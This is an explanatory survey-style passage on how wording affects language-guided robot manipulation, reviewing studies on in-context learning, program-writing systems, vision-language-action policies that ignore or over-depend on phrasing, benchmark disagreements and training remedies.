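RoboPrompt normally needs recorded demonstrations of the task that the robot is about to perform. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether demonstrations of other tasks are enough. Its method, X-ICM, uses a text format close to RoboPrompt's and has a library of 3,600 recorded demonstrations covering 18 simulated tasks. It was tested on 23 tasks that are not in the library. Thirteen of these resemble a library task in their objects or movements, and the other ten do not.

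To choose demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator to predict how a scene will look when a task is finished, given the first image and a description of the task. The features that the generator computes along the way capture something of what the task changes. If $f_u$ is the list of features for the new task and $f_i$ the list for recorded demonstration $i$, their similarity is

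$$R_i = \frac{f_u \cdot f_i}{\|f_u\|\,\|f_i\|} .$$

X-ICM puts the 18 most similar demonstrations in the prompt, starting with the most similar, and adds the new task at the end.

X-ICM succeeded in 30.1% of rollouts with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B as the language model, and in 23.5% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The best other system, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0, reached 17.5% after fine-tuning on the 18 library tasks. X-ICM's success rate ranged from under 1% for scooping with a spatula to 99% for pulling out a USB stick, where π0 was almost as good. On the library tasks, with matching demonstrations in the prompt, X-ICM scored 60.4% and π0 70.5%. In-context learning therefore did better only on tasks for which π0 had no training data.

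Zhou and colleagues compared their way of choosing demonstrations with random choice and with two general-purpose image models, CLIP and DINOv2:

| How X-ICM chose its demonstrations | 13 related tasks | 10 unrelated tasks | All 23 | Standard deviation over three test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.7% | 18.0% | 25.2% | 3.2 |
| CLIP features | 32.1% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 2.9 |
| DINOv2 features | 33.7% | 19.3% | 27.4% | 2.5 |
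| Predicted outcome of the task | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% | 1.0 |

Choosing at random lowered success by about five percentage points, or a sixth. Most of the loss was on the related tasks, which makes sense because the library contains little that is useful for the others, however carefully the software searches it. Three test runs are too few to measure the gap precisely.

The last column also bears on sensitivity. With 575 rollouts per test run, chance alone would make the average vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the standard deviation was 3.2 points, which suggests that some draws of demonstrations worked better than others, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

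Success rose quickly as the number of demonstrations grew from one to 12, then levelled off. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of demonstrations. Among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, success ranged from 9.5% to 23.5%. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap between Llama 3 8B (28.3%) and the slightly smaller Qwen2 7B (48.8%).

X-ICM places the most similar demonstration farthest from the question, but in GPT-3 the last demonstration had the most influence. If Qwen2.5 behaves the same way, X-ICM gives the most influential position to its least similar demonstration, and reversing the list might help. The ablations in the main text don't test a different order.

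### Rewording the robot's command

Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reworded the commands in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*. In an earlier version, titled *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, they reported that the success rate of a system called VIMA fell by an average of 19.4 percentage points over four simulated tasks when they reworded the commands, and by 29.1 points when they changed the images. The latest version, from March 2025, adds a second system, Instruct2Act, and reports average falls of 22.2 points for VIMA and 14.6 for Instruct2Act, but these averages combine changes to the wording with changes to the images.

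VIMA provides only weak evidence about in-context learning in general models because it is a policy trained specifically on robot tasks, with prompts that mix text and pictures. The commands follow a fixed pattern, such as "Put the red swirl block into the purple container", and use a small vocabulary, so a synonym may have appeared rarely or never in VIMA's robot training. Instruct2Act is more relevant because it passes the command to GPT-4 Turbo, which writes instructions for the robot to execute. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, calculated from the scores in the latest version.

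| Command | VIMA | Instruct2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| Synonyms for the objects' names | 64.0% | 11.3% |
| Synonyms for the descriptive words | 65.0% | 13.4% |
| Sentence rephrased or reordered | 70.4% | 16.3% |
| Extra descriptive detail | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Across the four kinds of rewording, the average success rate fell by 19 points to 66.0% for VIMA and by 15 points to 12.7% for Instruct2Act. VIMA lost more points but kept 77% of its original success rate, while Instruct2Act kept only 46%.

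Instruct2Act's figures may rest on very few attempts. Wu and colleagues state that they measured success over 150 tasks, but one of its scores with the original wording is 3.4%, which 150 attempts can't produce (five successes would be 3.3% and six would be 4.0%). That score matches one success in 29, and several others match whole numbers of successes in 24 or 29. Instruct2Act also did better on harder versions of some tasks, succeeding at simple pick-and-place 47.4% of the time with familiar objects and 79.3% with new ones. Wu and colleagues credit GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning for gains like this, but small samples could account for part of them.

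A more serious doubt is whether the rewordings preserved the meaning. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each new command carried the same information as the original. For VIMA on pick-and-place, the average similarity after replacing object names was 0.093 in the earlier version of the study and 0.993 in the latest. Both versions report the same success rate (66.7%) and the same measured similarity of VIMA's actions (0.760), so they appear to describe the same experiment but give opposite results on whether the new commands kept the original meaning.

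The earlier version also acknowledges that, for tasks with steps in a fixed order, the rewordings tended to omit crucial steps. A robot that follows such a command can be expected to fail. The affected task, picking up objects in order and then putting them back, had by far the largest fall for VIMA, from 48% to 11% on average. Without it, VIMA's average fall under rewording is 13 points instead of 19. Some of the rewordings for the other tasks were also unlike anything most people would say, such as one that replaces "red swirl block" with "vibrant, crimson block adorned with mesmerizing swirling patterns".

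The changes to the images mostly did not test language. On pick-and-place, VIMA succeeded in 98.7% of cases with a blurred image but only 13.3% with a rotated one. Rotating the image moves every object in it but not the real objects, so an arm guided by the image will reach for the wrong place.

Wu and colleagues regard this sensitivity to phrasing as specific to robots, because a model like GPT-4 usually gives the same answer to two phrasings of a question about the capital of France. That question is unusually easy, and models change their answers much more often when hard questions are rephrased. A fair comparison would use text questions that GPT-4 Turbo answers correctly about as often as Instruct2Act completes its tasks.

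### How errors add up over a task

Wu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect trouble in robots. Let $\delta$ be the largest chance that a policy chooses a wrong action at any one step in a familiar situation, and $T$ the number of steps. They give the probability of a mistake over the whole task as

$$\Delta \le \delta T + (1-\delta)\bigl(\delta (T-1) + (1-\delta)\cdots\bigr) \approx O(\delta T^2) ,$$

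so the error seems to grow with the square of the task's length.

A probability can't grow in this way. With a 1% chance of error at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\% .$$

Even if the steps aren't independent, the chance that the first error happens at any given step is at most $\delta$, so the total chance of an error can't exceed $\delta T$, which is 20% here.

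The formula does describe a different quantity. Suppose that the first error takes the robot into a situation unlike its training, for instance with the block lying on its side, and that the policy then gets every later step wrong. An error at the first step costs $T$ wrong steps, an error at the second costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\delta\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{\delta\, T(T+1)}{2} ,$$

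or 2.1 in the example. It would be 0.2 if each error affected only its own step. The quadratic term therefore limits the expected accumulated cost of drifting into unfamiliar situations. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the limit on wrong steps almost fourfold, to 8.2, while the chance of any error rises from 18% to 33%.

A small effect of wording could matter for a robot because errors can accumulate over many steps. If a rewording raised the chance of error from 1% to 3% per step, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps would rise from 18% to 46%. This assumes that the rewording makes each step slightly less reliable. It may instead lead the model to misread the command at the start and choose the wrong object, in which case the robot would fail even at a short task.

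The drift also depends on the type of system. Wu and colleagues' formula suits a policy that observes the scene again before each action. RoboPrompt generates all its poses at once from a single description, so unfamiliar scenes during execution can't affect the later poses. But it also can't correct a mistake, so if the gripper misses the block at the second pose, the remaining poses accomplish nothing.

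Zhou and colleagues measured how success declined over a longer task on a real arm. They divided clearing a table into three parts and counted each part as a success only if the earlier ones had succeeded. In 20 rollouts, X-ICM stacked the cups in eight (40%), then put them on a plate in five (25%), and then placed a mango on top in one (5%). The parts were not equally difficult, since most of the failures came in the first part and only one of the five attempts that reached the mango succeeded. No part matched a task in the prompt, so each was harder than it would be for a robot with relevant demonstrations.

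### A language model that writes the robot's program

Models have improved a great deal since those experiments. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, posted in July 2026, Chen, Jain and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a system called ARCHITECT. Opus writes a program rather than writing poses directly, and the program calls separate tools to find objects in the camera image, choose a grip and plan a path for the arm.

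If the program fails, a person describes what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top". Opus revises the program, and ARCHITECT stores the lesson as short text or code. ARCHITECT includes all the stored lessons in later prompts, so in-context learning carries over from one task to the next. In a test with six participants, none of the programs succeeded on a second task without lessons from the first, but four succeeded with them.

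In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues ran five systems on eight tasks with a real arm, ten rollouts for each system on each task, or 400 in total. They changed the objects' positions and the phrasing of the command for every rollout. These are the successes out of ten for π0.5, a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence, and for ARCHITECT with corrections from either another model or a person:

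| Task | π0.5 | ARCHITECT, model's corrections | ARCHITECT, human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Block into basket | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Baseball into bucket | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Fold a cloth | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Banana from under a cloth | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total out of 80 | 29 | 30 | 65 |

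Chen and colleagues report that the performance of π0.5 and its predecessor on the same task varied with the phrasing, whereas ARCHITECT was robust to it. They present this as an observation and give no success rates for individual phrasings in the main text.

The experiment could hardly have measured the effect of phrasing. Each new wording came with a new arrangement of objects, so either could have caused a failure. Each task had ten rollouts with ten phrasings, so each phrasing was tried only once. On the first two tasks, π0.5 succeeded 19 times out of 20 despite the changes in wording. On the last three it never succeeded, so no phrasing could have made it worse. Wording could have mattered only in the 30 rollouts on the three tasks in between.

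ARCHITECT also had more preparation than π0.5. Before the counted rollouts, it had up to five practice attempts at each task, with a correction from a human expert after each. π0.5 had no practice attempts and can't use such corrections without retraining. When the corrections came from another model instead, ARCHITECT did about as well overall as π0.5. Its higher total with human corrections therefore doesn't show that writing programs makes a robot less sensitive to wording.

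Having Opus write a program to control the arm could plausibly make the robot less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. If "put the banana on the plate" and "set the banana down on the dish" lead Opus to write the same program, the difference in wording has no further effect on the arm. However, the program has to pass the objects' names to the tool that finds them in the image, and that tool may recognise "plate" more reliably than "dish".

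Results for Instruct2Act, which also has a language model write commands for the robot, give this idea mixed support. Wu and colleagues tested it on harder versions of two tasks, with new objects or new combinations of familiar ones. Success averaged 56% with the original wording, 44% when they rephrased the sentence or added detail, and 21% when they replaced the objects' names or descriptions with synonyms. On the easier versions of all four tasks, the two kinds of rewording lowered success by about the same amount.

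## Robot policies trained on language commands

In a system such as ARCHITECT, a language model turns the command into a program that a person can read. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such step, so a change in wording can directly affect any of the arm's movements.

### From images and a command to movement

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, describe a VLA as a function that chooses an action $a_t$ at each step $t$:

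$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l) .$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$ (usually camera images and the state of its joints), $l$ is the command, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The observation changes as the arm moves, while the command stays the same throughout the rollout. The network converts the images and the command into tokens and processes them together.

Some VLAs output a movement one token at a time, as a language model writes text. π0.5 instead uses flow matching. It joins a pretrained vision-language model to a second network, called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few small steps until they form a movement that fits the images and the command. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, each action consists of seven numbers that specify how the gripper should move, turn, and open or close. π0.5 produces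 several actions at once. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats the process.

Unlike RoboPrompt, such a policy can detect that the gripper missed an object and try again. But the random starting numbers make results vary between runs, so comparing two commands requires many rollouts of each.

### How fine-tuning can narrow a policy's language

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model that has learned from a great variety of text and images. They then train it on recorded demonstrations, and usually fine-tune it for a particular robot or benchmark. LIBERO pairs each of its 130 tasks with one fixed command. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out, the test commands are the same as the training commands, and only the objects' starting positions change slightly. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who built X-ICM.)

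Fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. If a scene always comes with the same command, the policy can reproduce the movements just as well by ignoring it. If ten commands share a scene, the policy has to tell them apart, but it can use any difference between the sentences to do so. It can treat "turn on the stove" as a label for one movement without retaining the knowledge that "switch on the cooker" means the same thing.

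A policy can score well on LIBERO without processing free-form language. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested MINERVA, a policy that has about half a million parameters and converts each command to a task number. It succeeded in 93.9% of rollouts.

Fine-tuning on fixed phrases could therefore make a policy depend too much on the exact wording of a command, or hardly use the command at all. Researchers have found both failures, sometimes in the same policy.

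### Edits of one word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui tested whether robot policies depend on how a command is worded. They ran π0 on simulated copies of real tabletop set-ups and π0.5 on LIBERO. π0's fine-tuning data already included rephrased commands, which should have made it more tolerant of changes in wording.

A language model proposed sets of phrases that differed by one edit, based on scores from earlier rollouts. Watts and Cui then ran π0 72 times with each phrase, three times on each of 24 arrangements of the objects. They ran π0.5 once on each of 50 arrangements. The phrases in a set faced the same arrangements, so a lucky layout can't explain the differences between them. Some of these were very large:

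| Policy | Command | Success | Edited command | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

Some of these differences have a plausible cause. "Hot plate" contains "plate", also the name of another common object in LIBERO, so the command may have sent the arm to the wrong place. Others are harder to explain. "Turn on the stove" is a standard LIBERO command, yet it did far worse than "fire up the stove" on that task. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, perhaps because the tokenizer splits the two spellings differently. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so a rule like "always mention the colour"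 would not work. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success for both policies, by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5.

Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5. On tasks from its fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs showed a statistically significant difference of at least 18 points. On other tasks, only 5% did. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that performance on the fine-tuned tasks depends on memorised phrasings, so changing a single word can disrupt it.

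The language model saw earlier scores when it chose the edits, so the 44% doesn't measure how often an ordinary edit would cause trouble. The 5% rate may be due to chance. Watts and Cui called a difference significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They estimate that about 21 of the 426 pairs would pass that test even if wording had no effect. Chance can't explain a rate of 44%, or a difference between 100% and 2%.

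They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 by hand, because the phrase that did worse could have referred to more than one object in the scene. Removing these sets is consistent with the definition of a meaning-preserving change, but it makes the results depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

Requests that weren't chosen for their effect on the robot give a better idea of what users would experience. Watts and Cui collected 37 survey responses from acquaintances aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. Over 12 tasks, π0 succeeded in 36.1% of rollouts with the standard commands, 23.0% with the respondents' requests and 24.5% with deliberately convoluted commands. The comparison with the standard commands is rough because each task had only one.

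π0.5 coped much better with everyday language on the tasks it knew. On ten fine-tuned tasks, it succeeded in 93.6% of rollouts with natural rephrasings that a model had written. In a similar comparison on ten fine-tuned tasks, success was 97% with the standard commands and 47% with convoluted ones. A fine-tuned policy can therefore handle most ordinary rewordings and still fail almost completely on a few. About nine of the 200 natural rephrasings in the test called the stove a "hot plate", a "hotplate" or a "burner".

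### Searching for the best phrase

Watts and Cui also asked how much a policy could gain from better wording alone. A model wrote 16 versions of each command, the simulator scored them, and the model used those scores to write 16 more. After three rounds, Watts and Cui kept the highest-scoring version. With π0, each version took 36 rollouts, or 1,728 for all 48 versions of a command.

With the standard commands, π0 scored 21 points higher on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. With the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. The best of 48 noisy scores is usually partly luck, so Watts and Cui tested the winning phrases again. The phrases raised scores by as much on six arrangements that hadn't been used to select them.

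They conclude that much of the apparent difficulty with new tasks comes from phrasing. This holds for π0, but its tasks counted as unfamiliar if the standard command contained a noun missing from the training commands, which favors a search for better words. For π0.5, the unfamiliar tasks were missing from its fine-tuning altogether. The best phrases raised its success from 97% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 52% to 66% on unfamiliar ones, which reduced the gap only from 45 points to 33.

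The search shows what a policy can do, but a user can't run hundreds of simulated attempts before giving a robot a simple command. Watts and Cui therefore also developed general rules for rewriting commands, one of several remedies researchers have tried.

### Commands that hardly matter

On the unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 52% of rollouts with standard commands, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with convoluted ones. The policy may be robust to changes in wording, or it may have acted mostly on what was in front of the camera rather than on the command.

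In one test by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the command was "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." When they replaced it with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm moved in almost the same way and still reached for the salad dressing. When they kept the command but put alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, it grasped at the empty spot. They conclude that the policies they tested (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) largely replay memorised movements.

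The nonsense commands come from a single illustrated task. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent about ordinary paraphrases. Its introduction reports severe sensitivity to them, but its results describe apparent stability caused by overfitting. *LIBERO-Plus*, another extension of LIBERO from 2025, has a similar tension. According to Watts and Cui, changing the command lowered the scores of its ten VLAs by 14 to 50 points, but *LIBERO-Plus* also concludes that much of their apparent robustness comes from ignoring the command.

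Both findings can be true because LIBERO's scenes differ in how much they reveal. In the Object suite, each scene comes with one target object. In the Goal suite, ten commands share one scene, so the images alone can't show which task to do. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the object names in each command with random nouns, or the whole command with an unrelated sentence. Dong and colleagues translated the commands into nine languages. These are π0.5's success rates at the original tasks:

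| LIBERO suite | Standard command | Random nouns | Random sentence | Average over nine translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 72.5% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 73.0% |

The first three columns of results come from Jiang and colleagues. The last comes from Dong and colleagues, whose English scores were within about a point of the standard scores here. A random sentence preserved most of the original success in three suites, but in the Goal suite it reduced success to roughly what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, fell even further in that suite, from 97.5% to 4.0%.

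π0.5 did about as well with translated commands as with random English sentences, so it apparently got little from the translations' meaning. Faulty translation is an unlikely cause, since Dong and colleagues had people check the translations and also translated them back into English. The policies' predictions from the back-translated commands matched those from the original commands in 98% to 99% of cases.

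π0.5 may have identified most Goal commands by their sentence pattern, which would help explain the 81.5% with random nouns in a suite where the command matters so much. Five of the ten commands are recognisable without their nouns, such as the only one that begins with "push". Three others have the form "put the … on the …", and two have "put the … on top of the …". A policy that used only the words other than nouns, and always did the same task for each of these two patterns, would get seven of the ten right.

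### Testing for both failures

If the scene alone shows which task to do, a policy can ignore the command and still pass a test of paraphrases. Robustness to rewording therefore counts as language understanding only if the policy also changes its behaviour when the meaning changes. An experimenter can check this by giving the robot two more commands in the same scene, a paraphrase of the original and a request for a different task that the robot is able to do.

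| | Does the new task when the meaning changes | Keeps doing the old task |
|---|---|---|
| **Still succeeds after rewording** | Follows the meaning of the command | Ignores the command |
| **Fails after rewording** | Depends on particular phrases | Unfamiliar wording disrupts it, but meaning doesn't guide it |

The new task has to be one the robot can already do, or a failure might reflect a lack of skill. The scene also has to stay the same, because moving the objects could also change the robot's behaviour. Running the policy with a random sentence shows how often it can succeed from the scene alone. On the Long suite, a paraphrase score of 75% would be no better than π0.5's 78.6% with a random sentence. On the Goal suite, the same score would show that the policy had acted correctly on most of the paraphrases.

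Jiang and colleagues tested commands whose meaning had been changed. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they asked for one of the other visible objects, all of which the policies had seen in training. They also tested two policies on a real arm in six scenes. The table shows how often the arm clearly moved toward each object.

| Setting and policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
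|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real arm, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real arm, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Learning to predict this did not make them more responsive to the command.

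π0.5 performed differently across suites in the two experiments. On LIBERO-Object, it kept succeeding when random nouns replaced the object names, but rarely picked up a different object when the command named one, so it belongs in the "ignores the command" cell. On the Goal suite, it carried out each of ten different commands in the same scene about 98% of the time, so it responded to changes in meaning. But it failed when the same commands were given in another language, which places it in the "depends on particular phrases" cell. The difference suggests that policies learn to use language where the training data require it, and only in the form the data contain.

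The real-arm results are important because most of this research takes place in simulation. They show that a policy can ignore a changed command outside a simulator too, but they don't cover paraphrases. The comparison between ARCHITECT and π0.5 used a real arm, but it couldn't separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of the objects' positions. The evidence that a single word can turn success into failure therefore comes from simulated robots.

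### Where the command loses influence

A policy might pick up the wrong object because its network no longer encodes which object the command named. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the network's hidden states. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning, which rules out a complete loss of the information. This isn't very surprising, though, because the probes were applied to the command's tokens, and the object's name is one of the things that distinguish those commands.

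The command also affected how the network calculated its movements. Jiang and colleagues converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into provisional actions and compared these with the provisional actions under the original command. A random sentence changed them most, followed by the name of another visible object, then the name of an object that wasn't in the scene. So the policies reacted to a new target, but seldom strongly enough to make the arm go there.

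The clearest evidence of a cause comes from comparing π0.5 before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Before, its hidden states for the command tokens clustered by the requested object. Afterwards, they still did so in the first layer, but in the middle layers they clustered mainly by scene. A separate analysis split the hidden states into 12 components. From the second layer onward, the scene explained more of the variation in all 12 after fine-tuning, and the requested object explained less. One would expect this if fine-tuning trained the network to identify the task from the scene alone.

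Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this shift causes the failures. To show that, they would have to restore the earlier organisation and check whether the arm then went to the requested object. They also give an example that fits the same account, though it is only one case, in which the command changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce but the network's attention, and then the gripper, stayed on the tomato sauce.

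They also used attention to estimate how much each kind of input contributed to the action, but the results are harder to interpret. For π0.5, command tokens contributed 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real arm and under 2% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. They describe this contribution as weak, but a random sentence still lowered π0.5's success on RoboTwin from 72.8% to 48.9%, so an input that receives little attention can still have a large effect. A command may need to supply only one fact, such as which jar to pick up, while the images have to guide the whole movement.

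### Which steps depend on language

Dong and colleagues looked at when the command matters during a rollout. They measured how strongly the predicted action would respond to a small change in the command tokens, $g_t^{\text{lang}}$, and in the image tokens, $g_t^{\text{vis}}$. Their measure of language sensitivity at step $t$ is essentially the ratio of the two:

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}}} .$$

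The ratio varied widely over a rollout. At steps where it was high, a translated command also tended to move the hidden states further from those produced by the English command. Both policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, showed this pattern. The affected steps were often the same for all nine languages, which suggests that they depend more on the task than on the language.

Dong and colleagues examined 100 failed rollouts and identified the first action in each that made success impossible. The arm was moving towards its target in 53 cases, grasping an object in 18 and putting one down in 10. The other 19 involved drawers, doors, switches or pushing. The researchers infer that the policies mostly failed to connect the words of the command to the right thing in the scene.

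The inference is plausible, but the way errors are counted biases the result somewhat towards it. Almost every task begins with a movement towards a target, while only a few include a switch or a push, so the first movement has more chances to go wrong. An early error also keeps later ones from being recorded. Still, an arm that heads for the wrong object has usually made its mistake before it needs fine control. This differs from the earlier account, in which a rewording makes every step slightly less reliable.

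### Different tests, different rankings

Developers who want to choose a policy by its tolerance for rewording will also find that the available tests disagree. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released policies on standard LIBERO and two of its extensions. LIBERO-Para rewords the commands without changing the task and takes 4,092 rollouts. LIBERO-Plus has one language condition and six others that change things such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout. Each score below is the average of three complete runs.

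| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Plus, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% | 83.9% | 75.1% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% | 91.1% | 78.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% | 89.1% | 80.5% |

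Wang and colleagues consider only the first three rows reliable enough for strict comparisons, because they could not fully reproduce or verify the official procedure for the others. Among those three, scores on the standard commands differ by less than 1.5 points, while scores on LIBERO-Para differ by 23 points. Standard LIBERO scores are therefore almost no help in predicting how much a policy's score will drop when the wording changes.

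A policy that tolerates visual changes may still be sensitive to changes in its commands. π0.5 has the highest score in the last column but ranks fourth on LIBERO-Para, and the rank correlation between those two columns across the six policies is 0.09. The correlation between the two language tests is higher, at 0.60, but Cosmos Policy still ranks second on one and fifth on the other. These correlations are rough because they are based on only six policies.

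The size of the loss depends just as much on who wrote the rewordings. On known tasks, π0.5 scored 94% with Watts and Cui's natural rephrasings and 47% with their convoluted ones. Its two scores in the table, 86% and 71%, lie between these. The tests also use different sets of tasks, so not all of the variation comes from the wording. But a claim like "π0.5 loses 25 points under paraphrase" means little without a description of the paraphrases.

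In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ARCHITECT, tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, with 200 rollouts per strength. Their results illustrate another problem, the choice of baseline. π0.5's success rate was 97% with no disturbance, then 71%, 70.5% and 68.5% as they replaced more words with synonyms.

Most of that loss may not come from the wording. Light JPEG compression, which barely alters an image, also reduced π0.5's success rate to 74.5%, and a slight change in brightness reduced it to 74%. Yet with five extra objects on the table, the rate was 93%. Something other than the intended disturbance may have lowered success in many of these runs. Compared with the runs on compressed images, rather than the undisturbed runs, the synonyms lowered success by only about 4 to 6 points.

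One of Chen and colleagues' results is too large for this to explain. When they added a distracting clause to the command without changing the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.5% and that of another VLA, AVA-VLA, to 1.5%. The other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their original success. A competing clause could confuse a person too, but it probably wouldn't make them fail nearly every time. These two policies were clearly responding to language, since the extra words stopped them from doing a task they could otherwise do more than 90% of the time.

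Outside a benchmark, a new phrasing may come with a shifted camera or dimmer light. Sawada and Kasahara combined paraphrases with five other disturbances and compared the results from identical starting positions. At medium strength, OpenVLA-OFT failed from 13.5% of these positions under the combination, although it had succeeded under each disturbance separately. From another 13.75%, it succeeded under the combination after failing at least one of the separate tests. The two groups almost cancelled out, so the change in more than a quarter of the outcomes barely showed in the average. When they repeated the full set of tests for three policies that act partly at random, the rates of both kinds of change stayed within three percentage points. They did not repeat the tests for OpenVLA-OFT.

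## Ways to reduce the sensitivity

Nobody can yet reliably predict which wording of a request will fail, so most remedies are meant to make the wording matter less. Some change how developers train the model. Others leave the model unchanged and combine several answers, rewrite the request or check the output. A robot can also ask the user what they meant.

### Training on several phrasings

The simplest change to training is to show the model each example in several phrasings with the same correct answer. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compares this with two more elaborate methods. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), adds a method of his own.

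Both studies used four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks, each with 5 to 15 phrasings written by people. The score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer, from 0 to 100. These are the September paper's results for training on one phrasing per dataset and on several:

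| Model | Average score, one phrasing | Average score, several | Worst phrasing, one | Worst phrasing, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.9 | 53.4 | 21.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 64.5 | 51.9 | 49.3 |

The small models improved most, especially on their worst phrasing. Extra training steps don't explain this, because five passes over the single-phrasing data raised the small models' averages only to 49.4 and 51.9. The largest Llama model's score on its worst phrasing fell slightly. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of the score, depending on the training method.

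The two studies disagree on how to arrange the phrasings. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using only one phrasing in each batch, the set of examples a model processes before updating its weights, to protect worst-case performance. The thesis recommends shuffling all the phrasings together. For Qwen3 0.6B, shuffling scored about one point higher in the thesis and about one point lower in the paper, so the arrangement probably matters less than having several phrasings. Choosing one good phrasing was not a substitute, because the best phrasing for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of the datasets.

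Fine-tuning on rephrased commands also helps robot policies. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui estimate that it raised π0's success on natural requests by a relative 20%. They found swings of up to 61 points from a one-word edit in the same policy, so a lot of sensitivity remained after the training.

### Penalizing disagreement

Ordinary training on several phrasings rewards correct answers but doesn't compare the model's outputs with one another. A method called PPCL adds a penalty when two phrasings of an example lead to different output probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

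$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{m(y)} .$$

PPCL's penalty is 0 when the probabilities match under both wordings. If "cupboard" has a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under the other, the penalty is 0.063. If the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the penalty is only 0.0002, even though the answer changes. PPCL therefore penalizes a changed answer very little when the top two answers are nearly tied.

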